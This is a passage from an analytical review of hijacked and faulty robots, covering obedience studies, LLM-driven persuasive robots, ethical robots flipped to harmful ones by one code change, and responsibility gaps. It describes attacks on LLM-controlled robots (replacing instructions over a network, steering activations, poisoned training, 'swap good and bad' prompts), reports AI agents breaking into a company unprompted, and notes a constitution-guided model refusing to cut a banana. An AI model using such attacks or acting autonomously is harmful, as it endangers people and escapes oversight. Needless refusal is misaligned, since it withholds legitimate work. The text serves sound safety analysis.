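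*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports further experiments in which about half of the participants again kept going for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The type of robot had no detectable effect, nor did whether people thought it was autonomous. Its perceived authority seemed to matter more. This is a concern for hospitals, because an intruder who takes over a hospital's robot also gains the authority of the hospital's uniform and logo.

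Other research on robot authority is less consistent. In one study McClurg reviews, people were more likely to obey a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter. In another, they complied more with a robot that did not act as an authority. In a third, they followed whichever teammate had authority, whether human or robot. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them, and may not accept that a robot has a right to punish. Perhaps people grant a robot authority for a particular job, so they might follow a guide robot's directions to an exit but not accept a fine from it.

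The evidence on *conformity*, which means changing one's answer to match other people's, is also mixed. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in 1951 that people would sometimes give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had. Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), in *Asch Meets HRI*, summarise attempts to repeat this with robots:

- Brandstetter and colleagues found that people conformed to a group of humans but not to a group of Nao robots.
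- Vollmer and colleagues found that adults resisted a group of robots while children aged seven to nine gave more wrong answers because of it.
- Salomons and colleagues used a game with no right answer, and people did conform to three small robots. They stopped once the robots had lost their credibility.
- Elson and colleagues put 119 people in a simulated video call with seven robots, and 52.1% did not conform, compared with 26% in Asch's experiment.

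The pattern makes sense if adults mostly treat robots as a source of information. They will ignore a robot that is wrong about a line they can see, but may listen to one when they have no better information. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, cite earlier evidence that people typically conform to robots only if they are unsure what to do. In their experiment, 75 people estimated lengths on a screen, saw a partner's estimate and could move their answer towards it. A third believed the partner was a human, a third a robot and a third a computer, although one algorithm produced all the estimates. People moved their answers furthest when they believed the partner was a robot, especially at the start, and the difference shrank as they saw more of its estimates. However, only the robot group had met their partner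 beforehand, which may explain some of the effect.

Uncertainty could also explain why the evacuation and line experiments had different results. A person in a smoky corridor doesn't know where the fire is and may reasonably think the robot does. People are most likely to be unsure in situations where bad advice is most dangerous.

### Robots that speak through language models

The robot at the dormitory could say only a few prepared phrases, so it couldn't answer the question about the swipe card. A robot that runs on a language model would have an answer, which probably matters because explanations seem to persuade people. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained its directions.

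Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, connected the humanoid robot Pepper to a version of GPT-4 and let it argue with 12 people. Each participant divided 100 Swiss francs among invented charities, then 20 school lessons among subjects, then 400 grams of food among types of ingredient. After each decision, the robot argued for whatever the participant had given the least. Participants accepted its suggestion 22 of 36 times (61%), most often about food (9 of 12) and least often about charities (6 of 12).

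The researchers chose which side the robot took regardless of whether the participant's choice was sensible, so its success did not depend on giving good advice. An attacker could presumably have chosen the side instead. One participant found the robot unpersuasive but still accepted all three of its suggestions, so people may not be good at noticing when a robot has influenced them.

But the robot asked for very little. In the charity task it always proposed moving 10 francs, the money was imaginary, and participants may have agreed just to end the conversation politely. Their wider views on the topics did not seem to change. The study also did not compare the robot with a human adviser or a printed leaflet, which might have been just as persuasive. The robot did not follow its instructions consistently. It kept pressing one participant after two clear refusals, and twice it failed to press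 at all.

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices online with a GPT-4 chat agent. The agent changed people's decisions more when it had information about either the topic or the person, such as their demographics, how readily they conform and what they had said in earlier conversations. Giving the agent an assertive, outgoing personality made no significant difference, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Agents without enough information about the topic sometimes made up their recommendations, so they could steer people wrongly even if no one had attacked them.

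This took place in a chat window, but a hijacked companion robot could have the same advantage. Someone with the access that Azdoufal had to Energize Lab's robots would know which worries a child had confided to the toy and could use them.

Warning people that a system makes mistakes may not protect them. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), the experimenter told participants that a robot was still learning to solve a set of puzzles and might get them wrong. A robot that had paid attention to them during an earlier task still won their trust, even when its answers were wrong. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) gave people a deliberately bad chatbot to help with computer security settings. Some participants had built up enough trust to excuse its bad advice, while others judged each answer separately. They quickly lost trust when an instruction did not match the screen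 in front of them. This is consistent with the conformity research, since people usually cannot check whether a firewall rule is wise the way they can check where a button is.

### Would people obey a hijacked robot?

In most of these experiments, the robot followed a script, was made to seem faulty or was controlled by a hidden researcher. The results suggest but do not prove that people would also obey a robot that an attacker had taken over. That inference is reasonable in one respect, because a person who has not noticed a hijacking is in the same position as the participants were. The dormitory experiment comes close to a staged attack, since a hidden stranger used a robot to get past a lock.

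But participants in a laboratory also have good reason to trust the robot, because they trust the people running the experiment. A university is unlikely to let its robot lead students into a fire, so students who follow it may be obeying the experimenter. This implied endorsement affects the evacuation and file-renaming studies most, and the dormitory study least. Some researchers have tried to remove it. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), the robot makes its request only after the researcher has declared the experiment over.

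Emergencies are particularly hard to stage. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, explain that people could panic and hurt themselves if a staged emergency is convincing, and that the data may not be useful if it isn't. They designed virtual emergencies with fires and gunmen instead. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them choose their own way out of a building, so that they don't think they have to follow it.

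Berzuk and colleagues add that researchers often stage studies of robot persuasion to exaggerate the effect, using robots that would not be feasible in real life. They still think the danger is real, because simple robots have also influenced people in realistic settings. In one study, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer.

The participants are also unrepresentative, since those at Harvard had an average age of 21 and many future users of care robots will be old or ill. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found concern that robots are especially likely to deceive people with dementia. Robots may also make people dependent on technology, which becomes a serious problem when one malfunctions. Patients who need a robot to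 get out of bed are less able than healthy students to avoid one they distrust.

In one of two studies that come closer to a direct test, the Georgia Tech researchers told several participants that the guide robot had broken down, and the participants still followed it through the smoke. But the robot was lit up and working again by then, so they may have assumed that somebody had repaired it.

In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family's healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants had to decide which to follow, and they tended to choose the robot. Their most common explanation for the disagreement was that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Some instead suspected a malfunction or interference by a third party, but many of them were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation. This happened whether the robot gave them a little or a lot of information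 about itself.

That is the best available evidence that suspicion alone does not stop people from complying, and this kind of advice could lead somebody to take a medicine twice. But the participants only suspected interference, which could have come from a relative as easily as a hacker, and nobody told them that a stranger was controlling the robot. People might behave very differently if they knew, as Swenson did when he switched off his vacuum and put it in the garage.

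## Whether built-in ethical rules make a hacked robot more dangerous

People often follow a robot that is wrong, so it would help if the robot could recognise bad advice before giving it. Researchers in *machine ethics* try to build robots that predict how their actions will affect people and reject actions that would cause harm. Such a delivery robot might refuse to send a visitor towards a fire, even if an intruder ordered it to. But an intruder who could change the robot's ethical rules might use the same predictions to do more harm.

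In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) argue that built-in ethical rules could make any robot more dangerous if it is hacked. They turned a helpful robot into a hostile one by changing a single line of code.

### The shell game

Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a woman playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and she bets on where it is. Her robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups. It points to the right one and stops her if she reaches for a wrong one.

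In the laboratory, two small Nao humanoids acted this out, one of them standing in for the woman. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. Only the assistant knew which button was correct. About once a second, its "ethical layer" went through three steps:

1. It listed five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.
2. It predicted where the "human" and the assistant would end up under each option. It inferred the human's goal from her direction of movement and assumed that she would go wherever the assistant pointed.
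3. It scored the predicted outcomes and chose the option with the highest score.

The score depended on *d*, the final distance in metres from the wrong button:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The robot assistant calculated one score for the human and another for itself. Either would score about 0.08 when standing on the wrong button and more than 0.99 when at least 75 centimetres away from it. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the line of code that determined which score counted. The ethical robot used the human's score, the competitive robot used its own, and the aggressive robot used the negative of the human's score.

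Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart, the assistant is standing midway between them, and the human is walking to the wrong one. Three of the options then score as follows.

| Option | Ethical | Competitive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.9994 | −0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.00 | 0.9994 | −1.00 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.0000 | −0.08 |

When the human heads for the wrong button, the ethical robot points to the correct one, which saves her from losing. The competitive robot walks to the correct button itself. This action scores only slightly higher than the alternatives because the formula rewards distance from the wrong button, but the robot chooses whichever action scores highest. For the aggressive robot, doing nothing and walking away are equally good because she loses either way. If she had been heading for the correct button, the aggressive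 robot would have pointed her to the wrong one, because that would have scored −0.08 and doing nothing −1.00.

The real robots behaved the same way. The competitive one went to the correct button whatever the human did, and blocked her if she was going there too. The aggressive one pointed her away from the correct button, or stood still if she was already making a mistake. The experiment was simple, and the stand-in human always obeyed the pointing, which real people would not always do. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", but it makes their argument easy to follow.

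### Testing the argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To help people, a robot must be able to predict what would harm them.
2. The same predictions can be used to harm them.
3. The rules that decide between helping and harming sit in a small place that somebody can alter.
4. Therefore building ethical robots makes unethical ones easier to build.

The first premise is true of robots that weigh up each situation, which machine ethicists call explicitly ethical, but not of implicitly ethical robots, whose design prevents harm without any moral reasoning. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a powered wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect something close. The wheelchair does not predict anyone's wishes, so an attacker has no such prediction to exploit.

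But implicit ethics can't prevent every wrong. Fabio Fossa, one of the contributors to that paper, imagines a robot that feeds a seriously ill patient who is of sound mind and has decided to stop eating. The robot never injures her, but it overrides her decision every time it brings the spoon. To avoid that wrong, the robot needs some information about what she wants, so the premise holds for much of what people would like care robots to do.

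The second premise is the best supported. Knowing that a patient is allergic to nuts is as useful for poisoning her as for feeding her safely. The experiments also show that what a corrupted robot can do depends on its physical abilities as well as its knowledge, a limit that Vanderelst and Winfield do not emphasise. The aggressive robot could make the human lose a game, but none of its five options would injure anyone, and the robots' controllers kept running separate collision avoidance.

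It is less clear how much the ethical layer adds to an attacker's power. Even a delivery robot without an ethical layer has to predict where patients will walk so that it can avoid them. An attacker who steers a robot remotely can also rely on their own understanding of what harms people, as the strangers who shouted racial slurs through Ecovacs vacuums did.

An ethical layer would be most useful to somebody attacking thousands of robots at once, because the attacker couldn't steer each one. Vanderelst and Winfield say it is "far more challenging" to turn robots without explicit ethics into weapons, and for such an attack they may be right. But all three of their experiments started with the ethical robot's code, so they did not test this claim.

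### Is there a line to change in a trained model?

The third premise is true of Walter, whose designers put the choice between helping and harming in one line of code. Winfield calls this kind of code "a single point of vulnerability". If a robot runs on a large neural network, any values it has come from training and are spread over billions of numbers, so nobody can reverse them by adding a minus sign to one line.

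Many robots with language models receive written instructions, which are short and easy to edit, so an attacker might only need to change those. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, found that somebody on the same network could replace a small social robot's instructions, although eleven attempts to manipulate it through conversation had failed. Eleven handwritten attempts are a weak test of the model's resistance, but the results show that a robot's instructions can be unprotected even when its model refuses harmful requests.

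A small change may be enough to alter trained values too. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a defence that pushes a model's internal activity towards concepts associated with safety. If defenders can do this, an attacker with access to the model's internals could presumably push the activity away from those concepts. Attackers can also corrupt the model during training, as the researchers with the toy knife did. Another survey, *From bits to atoms* (2026), lists planted words, manipulated scenes and false knowledge among the methods.

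A trained model's values are spread through its network, which leaves no single place where a hacker could easily change them. But the robot as a whole often still has an easy target, such as a page of instructions that developers may have given the model.

Even if ethical robots make unethical ones easier to build, they might prevent more harm than they enable. Vanderelst and Winfield compare three risks. A dishonest manufacturer could hide unethical behaviour in its products, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions, though the fear of exposure would discourage this. An owner or engineer could choose bad ethical settings, which manufacturers can prevent by not offering any settings. The most serious risk, in their view, is that somebody hacks the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turns the cars into weapons.

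### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield did not always think this risk was decisive. In 2014, a BBC interviewer asked him whether anyone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. He agreed, but had not yet realised how easy it was. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he described the experiments and still judged that the benefits "far outweigh the risks". He argued that driverless cars might leave no choice but to build ethical robots, and that engineers could protect the rules by having each robot check them with a secure server. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an early version of the paper, also supported building ethical robots, provided that laws governed their use.

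The 2018 version reports the same three experiments but now concludes that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong regulation. Winfield acknowledged this change in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), writing "Now I'm not so sure" about the earlier view that the benefits outweighed the risks.

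Winfield had lost confidence that engineers could keep attackers out, not because of a new experiment but because a determined hacker might steal the keys that protect the rules. The 2016 proposal was for the robot to shut down after a failed check, while the 2018 proposal was for it to carry on without its ethical rules. The later proposal makes sense only if an ordinary robot is safe enough to use without those rules; otherwise, shutting down is better.

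By 2019 Winfield valued ethical robots mainly as scientific experiments and remained sceptical about using them in the real world. There was little real-world use to judge, and *Machine Ethics*, which Winfield co-edited that year, lists only five experimental demonstrations.

### Replies from machine ethicists

Poulsen and colleagues were responding to a different critique, that the usual reasons for building moral machines are weak, but several of their points also apply to the hacking argument.

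Erica Neely points out that people can misuse almost anything, yet nobody insists that all objects be light because somebody might drop a heavy one from a window. This shows that the possibility of misuse isn't enough to condemn a technology, but the comparison is limited because an attacker could hack thousands of robots at once, while one person can't drop thousands of objects at once. Poulsen adds that possible misuse is a poor reason to stop research, and suggests giving safety priority over the robot's ethical decisions. A robotic wheelchair, for example, might let an impatient user steer but take back control before hitting someone. That would limit the damage from corrupted ethical rules, unless the attacker could also switch off the safety function.

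Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson warn against doing nothing, because companies are already building machines that act by themselves, and these will have no ethical constraints unless people insist on them. The Andersons would keep machines from acting alone where ethicists disagree about what is right. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues similarly find good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, along with risks that need managing.

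Alejandro Rosas argues that if a machine can learn facts about the whole world, including what hurts people, it would be unwise to leave out the knowledge that harm is bad. His argument is stronger now than in 2018, when engineers could choose between a robot with a detailed model of human preferences and a simpler one without it. Language models already learn a great deal about what people want and fear during training. Leaving the ethics out of a robot that runs on one would no longer keep that information from an attacker, and would remove a reason for the robot to refuse the attacker's commands.

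### Klincewicz's argument about autonomous weapons

Vanderelst and Winfield worry that ethical rules are so compact that an attacker can easily reverse them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, Klincewicz (2015) worries that the software needed to apply such rules would be too large to secure.

Klincewicz is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Soldiers become exhausted, frightened and angry, and some commit war crimes. Arkin proposes weapons with an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break the laws of war. If such weapons behaved better than soldiers, armed forces might even have a duty to use them. Klincewicz's reply runs as follows:

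1. A weapon can obey the laws of war only if it can recognise what is in front of it and work out which facts matter.
2. Software that can do this will be enormously complex.
3. Complex software tends to have more bugs, and attackers can use some bugs to take control.
4. Ethical autonomous weapons will therefore be especially open to hijacking.
5. Hijacked weapons would do far more harm than the misconduct they were supposed to prevent.
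6. Therefore the prospect of better behaviour does not justify deploying them.

The first step relies on what philosophers call the *frame problem*, the difficulty of considering what is relevant without also considering everything else. Klincewicz retells a story by Daniel Dennett in which a robot has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot, built to work out the consequences of its actions, is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third tries to identify which consequences are irrelevant, and the bomb explodes while it is listing them. A weapon that has found an enemy convoy near a hospital faces the same problem, and also has to tell fighters from civilians who look like them.

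A 2012 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks and also to resist tampering. Klincewicz concludes that these requirements conflict, because minimising unintended attacks takes complex software, which is harder to protect from tampering.

The link between complexity and hijacking is weaker than it looks, because more code usually means more bugs, but an attacker also has to reach them. The flaws in DJI's cloud service and the Unitree humanoid's Wi-Fi set-up, for example, had little to do with sophisticated decision-making. Klincewicz considers cutting a weapon off from all communication, which would make it very hard to hijack but would also prevent its commander from calling it back. The article also mentions militants in Iraq who recorded video from Predator drones. That was a serious breach, but watching a drone's video is much easier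 than steering the drone.

The fifth step matters most and has the least support. Klincewicz acknowledges in a note that the argument assumes hacked weapons would do significantly more harm than soldiers who break the rules. This could be true if an attacker captured many weapons at once, but it could be false if hijackings were rare and short, since soldiers do commit war crimes and such crimes are not especially rare.

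Klincewicz also sets aside machine learning, which now looks like the most promising solution to the frame problem. A current language model would probably account for the bomb on the wagon without proving anything about the walls. But such models are vulnerable to hidden triggers and misleading text, so ethical weapons may still be easy to subvert, more because of how they learn than because of the number of bugs in their code.

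A weapon without an ethical governor still needs complex software to find its targets. Klincewicz's reasoning therefore counts against autonomous weapons in general, and Klincewicz does conclude that nobody should deploy them. But the reasoning doesn't justify leaving the governor out of a weapon that an army will deploy anyway.

### Written constitutions for robots

In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Developers can now write a set of rules in ordinary language, called a *robot constitution*, and put it in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request.

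Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write the rules. The models added dangers to photographs of ordinary rooms, such as a chainsaw on a table, and wrote rules to prevent the resulting accidents. They then looked for cases where a rule gave a bad result and amended the rule. For instance, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, which might stop it from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

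The researchers measured how often a model's judgement of a proposed action matched people's. Guessing would match about half the time. Their ASIMOV benchmark draws on everyday scenes, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, while *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) uses dilemmas based on science fiction. Both studies also included an "adversary" test, the closest equivalent in a language model to Walter's minus sign, in which the model was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good.

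| Benchmark | Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| ASIMOV | 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| SciFi | None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| SciFi | Asimov's three laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| SciFi | 128 rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

In normal use, the constitutions in the table improved agreement by about 4 percentage points on ASIMOV and 12 to 16 on the science fiction dilemmas. The gains were much larger when the prompt swapped good and bad, but only with long constitutions. Asimov's amended laws gave the best result in normal use, but that result fell by more than half under the swapped prompt. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules are more reliable under such prompts because they need less moral interpretation. A model can check whether a robot has left a fenced area even if it has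 swapped good and bad. However, the best constitution on each benchmark is about 300,000 characters long, which slows the model down and is more than most people would read.

These figures probably overstate how much the constitutions help. Models without a constitution had to judge whether an action was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke the rules, which the other models had to answer. The science fiction results cover only 189 answers on which the human raters all agreed. All the figures in the table come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and they measure judgements about situations presented in text and images, not the movements of a robot.

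The adversary test was also gentler than a real attack. The prompt that swapped good and bad also told the model to keep strictly to its constitution, which no sensible attacker would do. Nobody tampered with the constitution itself, and *SciFi-Benchmark* acknowledges that the results assume an uncompromised model and constitution. A main attraction of a constitution is that people can read and change it, but an intruder with the access that Akingbola and colleagues demonstrated might also be able to change or delete it.

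Sermanet and colleagues ran a test closer to a real attack, in which a second model used a constitution to check the first. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) calls this general approach a guardrail, which tests a plan before the robot carries it out. Sermanet's team took seven harmful driving commands that other researchers had obtained by manipulating a model, such as one to hit a pedestrian, and asked the second model whether each was acceptable. It caught all seven with some constitutions, but only one when given a text saying that there were no rules.

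The test had only seven cases, and a checker that rejected every command would also have caught them all. Excessive rejection is a real concern, because in a live demonstration a constitution led the model to object to cutting a banana on the grounds that it was fragile. The second model also caught all seven commands without a constitution when its prompt asked it to reason step by step and warned it about manipulation. A separate check may therefore matter more than the exact rules, but the test assumed that the attacker had not also gained access to the checker.

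## Who is responsible for what a compromised or faulty robot does

A robot may hurt somebody whatever rules it has, and it cannot be held responsible itself. If it breaks a patient's hip, she may want an explanation, an apology, money for her treatment and perhaps punishment for whoever is at fault, and she may have to get these from different people. Moral blame depends mainly on what a person knew and could have done. Legal liability is a duty to pay, which the law sometimes imposes on people who did nothing wrong.

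### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and knew enough about the circumstances. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies these conditions to ordinary machines and tools. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody lighting a candle expects that. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a technician steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The technician has done nothing wrong, and society bears the loss.

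Matthias argues that learning machines don't fit this scheme:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their behaviour depends on experience that neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose.
3. People often cannot supervise these machines, which may be too fast for them or have information that they lack.
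4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control some of the things these machines do.
5. Therefore it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those things.

The result is a *responsibility gap*, a harm that seems to call for blame even though no person meets the usual conditions for it. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and then runs into a small child. He thinks such cases will become more common because society will not give up learning machines.

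Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender:

1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because the weapon can make choices that they did not predict or encourage.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine its targets.
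4. The weapon cannot, because answering for a killing means being open to punishment, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to bear responsibility for it.

Neither argument is about hacking or broken parts. Sparrow stipulates that the bombing was not a mistake, and Matthias writes about what machines learn. A delivery robot with a broken scanner is more like the exploding candle, for which Matthias would hold the manufacturer responsible. But Sparrow and Matthias both excuse people who lacked control, and a hospital that has lost control of its robot could offer the same excuse.

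### Robots under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that these arguments exaggerate how independently robots act. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible, having planned the robbery and supervised it. Robots likewise pursue goals that people set, under the supervision of people who can stop or update them. To find out who is responsible, Nyholm suggests asking:

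- Who is supervising the robot?
- Who can start it, take it over or stop it?
- Whose preferences does it follow?
- Who is best placed to observe what it does?
- Who understands how it works, at least in outline?

Ownership and people's jobs also help determine who is responsible. Nyholm adds that a machine's unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Somebody who chooses to use a dangerous machine that acts at random is responsible for the harm it does.

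A good reply to Matthias is that being unable to predict the robot dog's gallop does not excuse a manufacturer that could have predicted that a heavy, fast robot which changes its own gait would eventually run into someone. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers, but treats this as a separate point when it seems to be the main one.

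Nyholm intends his reply for robots that people can control or at least turn off, and he accepts that gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced robots. When the nurse presses "pause" and the delivery robot keeps moving, the hospital has lost control of it. If the robot has been hijacked, the answer to most of Nyholm's questions is the intruder, who can steer it and whose preferences it follows. If its scanner has failed, it is following nobody's preferences when it drives at the patient.

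To assign responsibility, it is better to ask who could have prevented the loss of control. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but may be to blame for setting out tired. Similarly, the people who decided how to wire the robot's stop button and whether to act on a security warning had control when they made those decisions. A gap in responsibility remains only if all these earlier decisions were reasonable. The unexplained sensor fault on Qantas Flight 72 comes close to such a case, although the software flaw that let the fault cause a dive was a human mistake.

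### When nobody is to blame

Even when a gap of this kind leaves no guilty person to punish, the victim can still be compensated. A manufacturer might owe compensation because it caused the injury, or a hospital because it benefited from the robot. Nyholm discusses a proposal to make all users of self-driving cars pay a tax or compulsory insurance, and an objection based on what the philosopher John Danaher calls the "retribution gap". People who have lost a relative often want somebody punished, and an insurance payment may not satisfy them.

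Some philosophers now think the harder problem is what to do when reducing harm conflicts with redress for victims. Suppose porters in a large hospital injure ten patients a year, always through carelessness, and robots would injure only four, but without anyone being at fault. Insisting on porters so that the hospital had somebody to blame would mean six more injuries a year. This looks perverse, because the reason for caring about redress is that people should not be injured in the first place. Simpson and Müller (2016) similarly argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that whether autonomous weapons distribute risk fairly matters more than who is responsible for what they do.

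The four patients injured by the robots may not be among the ten who would have been injured with porters. Some of them would have been unharmed if the hospital had kept its porters, so they were injured under a policy that made other people safer. That gives them a strong claim to compensation, though probably not a veto over the robots. It also gives the hospital a reason to arrange compensation before it buys the robots. The conflict between safety and accountability is often avoidable in practice, since a robot can injure fewer people and also keep records that show what went wrong.

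### Does a hacker close the gap?

A hijacker knows what they are doing and controls the robot while they do it, so hacking usually supplies the missing culprit. If there isn't enough evidence to identify the hijacker, they are still responsible, but the patient they wronged can't get an apology or any money from them. Swenson heard a stranger's voice coming from his vacuum, which is not enough to sue anyone. Tracing an attack is even harder, and matters more, if a foreign state may be behind it.

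An attacker may also have incomplete control, but this is a weak excuse for the harm that results. A badly made backdoor may be triggered by accident, and a program that spreads from robot to robot may reach machines its author did not know about. An arsonist who does not know who is asleep in a building is still to blame for their deaths, because the danger was obvious.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the attacker isn't a person. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. If such an agent hijacked a delivery robot without anyone telling it to, the patient would again face the problem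 Matthias began with, because a machine, not a person, would have carried out the attack. Nyholm's questions would probably lead to the company that ran and supervised the agent.

Even when a human attacker is identified, the hospital should be able to explain what happened, and somebody should have the job of preventing it from happening again. Holding the attacker fully to blame also doesn't reduce anyone else's blame. A burglar is fully to blame for a burglary, and a landlord who ignored complaints about the broken lock is to blame as well.

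A robot manufacturer that ignores a reported flaw is like a landlord who ignores a report of a broken lock, except that one flaw may expose thousands of homes. The manufacturer knows about the flaw and has the control to fix it, because it can send out an update. Some delays are acceptable, since a rushed fix can break a working robot. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of EU guidance, cost, commercial strategy and a company's appetite for risk do not by themselves justify leaving a known vulnerability unaddressed, but a short delay may be justified if, for example, an immediate fix would take a critical system offline unnecessarily.

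An owner who skips an update knows less than the manufacturer and is usually less responsible for what the robot does. The owner's share of responsibility depends on the warning they received, how easy the update was to install and how dangerous the robot is. A family that dismisses a vague notice about its vacuum has done little wrong. A hospital can reasonably spend a week testing an update before installing it, but testing does not excuse leaving a robot unprotected for a year. Owners are not to blame for flaws in the manufacturer's own servers, as in the DJI and Shark cases.

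The bystander who obeys a hijacked robot usually has the best excuse, because the robot gives them false information. Suppose it tells a visitor that the lift is on fire, and she pushes a patient's wheelchair down a corridor that leads to a steep ramp. She acted reasonably given what the robot told her, though her excuse would be weaker if the harm was obvious or she had time to ask a nurse. The residents who let a robot into a Harvard dormitory had some reason to refuse, given the warnings about strangers. Even if many people would have done the same, that does not fully excuse any of them. It does make designers and hospitals more responsible, because they should expect people to obey a robot with an official logo.

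### Whose reasons the robot follows

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to prevent responsibility gaps through design, so that nobody has to search for a culprit afterwards. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics worried that having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions was not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions:

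- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and that others may hold them to account for it.

Neither condition requires a person to steer the robot. The delivery robot can meet both while navigating on its own, as long as it stops for patients because the hospital cares about their safety, and someone understands its limits well enough to take responsibility for what it does.

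| Situation | Does it follow the right people's reasons? | Does it respond to the facts around it? | Can its behaviour be traced to somebody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes, if somebody in charge understands the robot |
| Hijacking | No, it follows the attacker's | Often, since the attacker may need working sensors | The attack leads to the attacker, and the weakness to whoever left it there |
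| Sensor failure | It still has the goal they gave it | No | Only if somebody understood how the sensor could fail |

A hijacked robot can track human reasons extremely well, but they are the wrong person's. If an intruder wants to frighten patients, the robot may respond to every change in the intruder's plan, and a human is certainly in control. It therefore matters that the tracking condition specifies whose reasons count, because a hijacker would satisfy a rule that only required a human in the loop.

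A hospital robot with a failed scanner still pursues the hospital's goal, but it is driving through a corridor that it wrongly represents as empty. The failure shows a lack of meaningful human control if nobody had considered what the robot would do without its scanner. A single failure does not show this by itself, just as one accident does not show that a driver can't drive.

The tracing condition also guards against scapegoating. Nyholm reports that after a fatal crash of a car on autopilot in 2016, Tesla stated that the customer was "always in control and responsible". A hospital might similarly name the ward nurse as the robot's supervisor. But a nurse with ten minutes of training doesn't understand the robot well enough to fill that role, and her pause button may not work. Naming her would make her responsible for the robot without giving her any control over it.

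### Who has to pay

Matthias's robot dog poses little difficulty under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if nobody was careless. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The law can therefore provide compensation even if philosophers still disagree about who is to blame.

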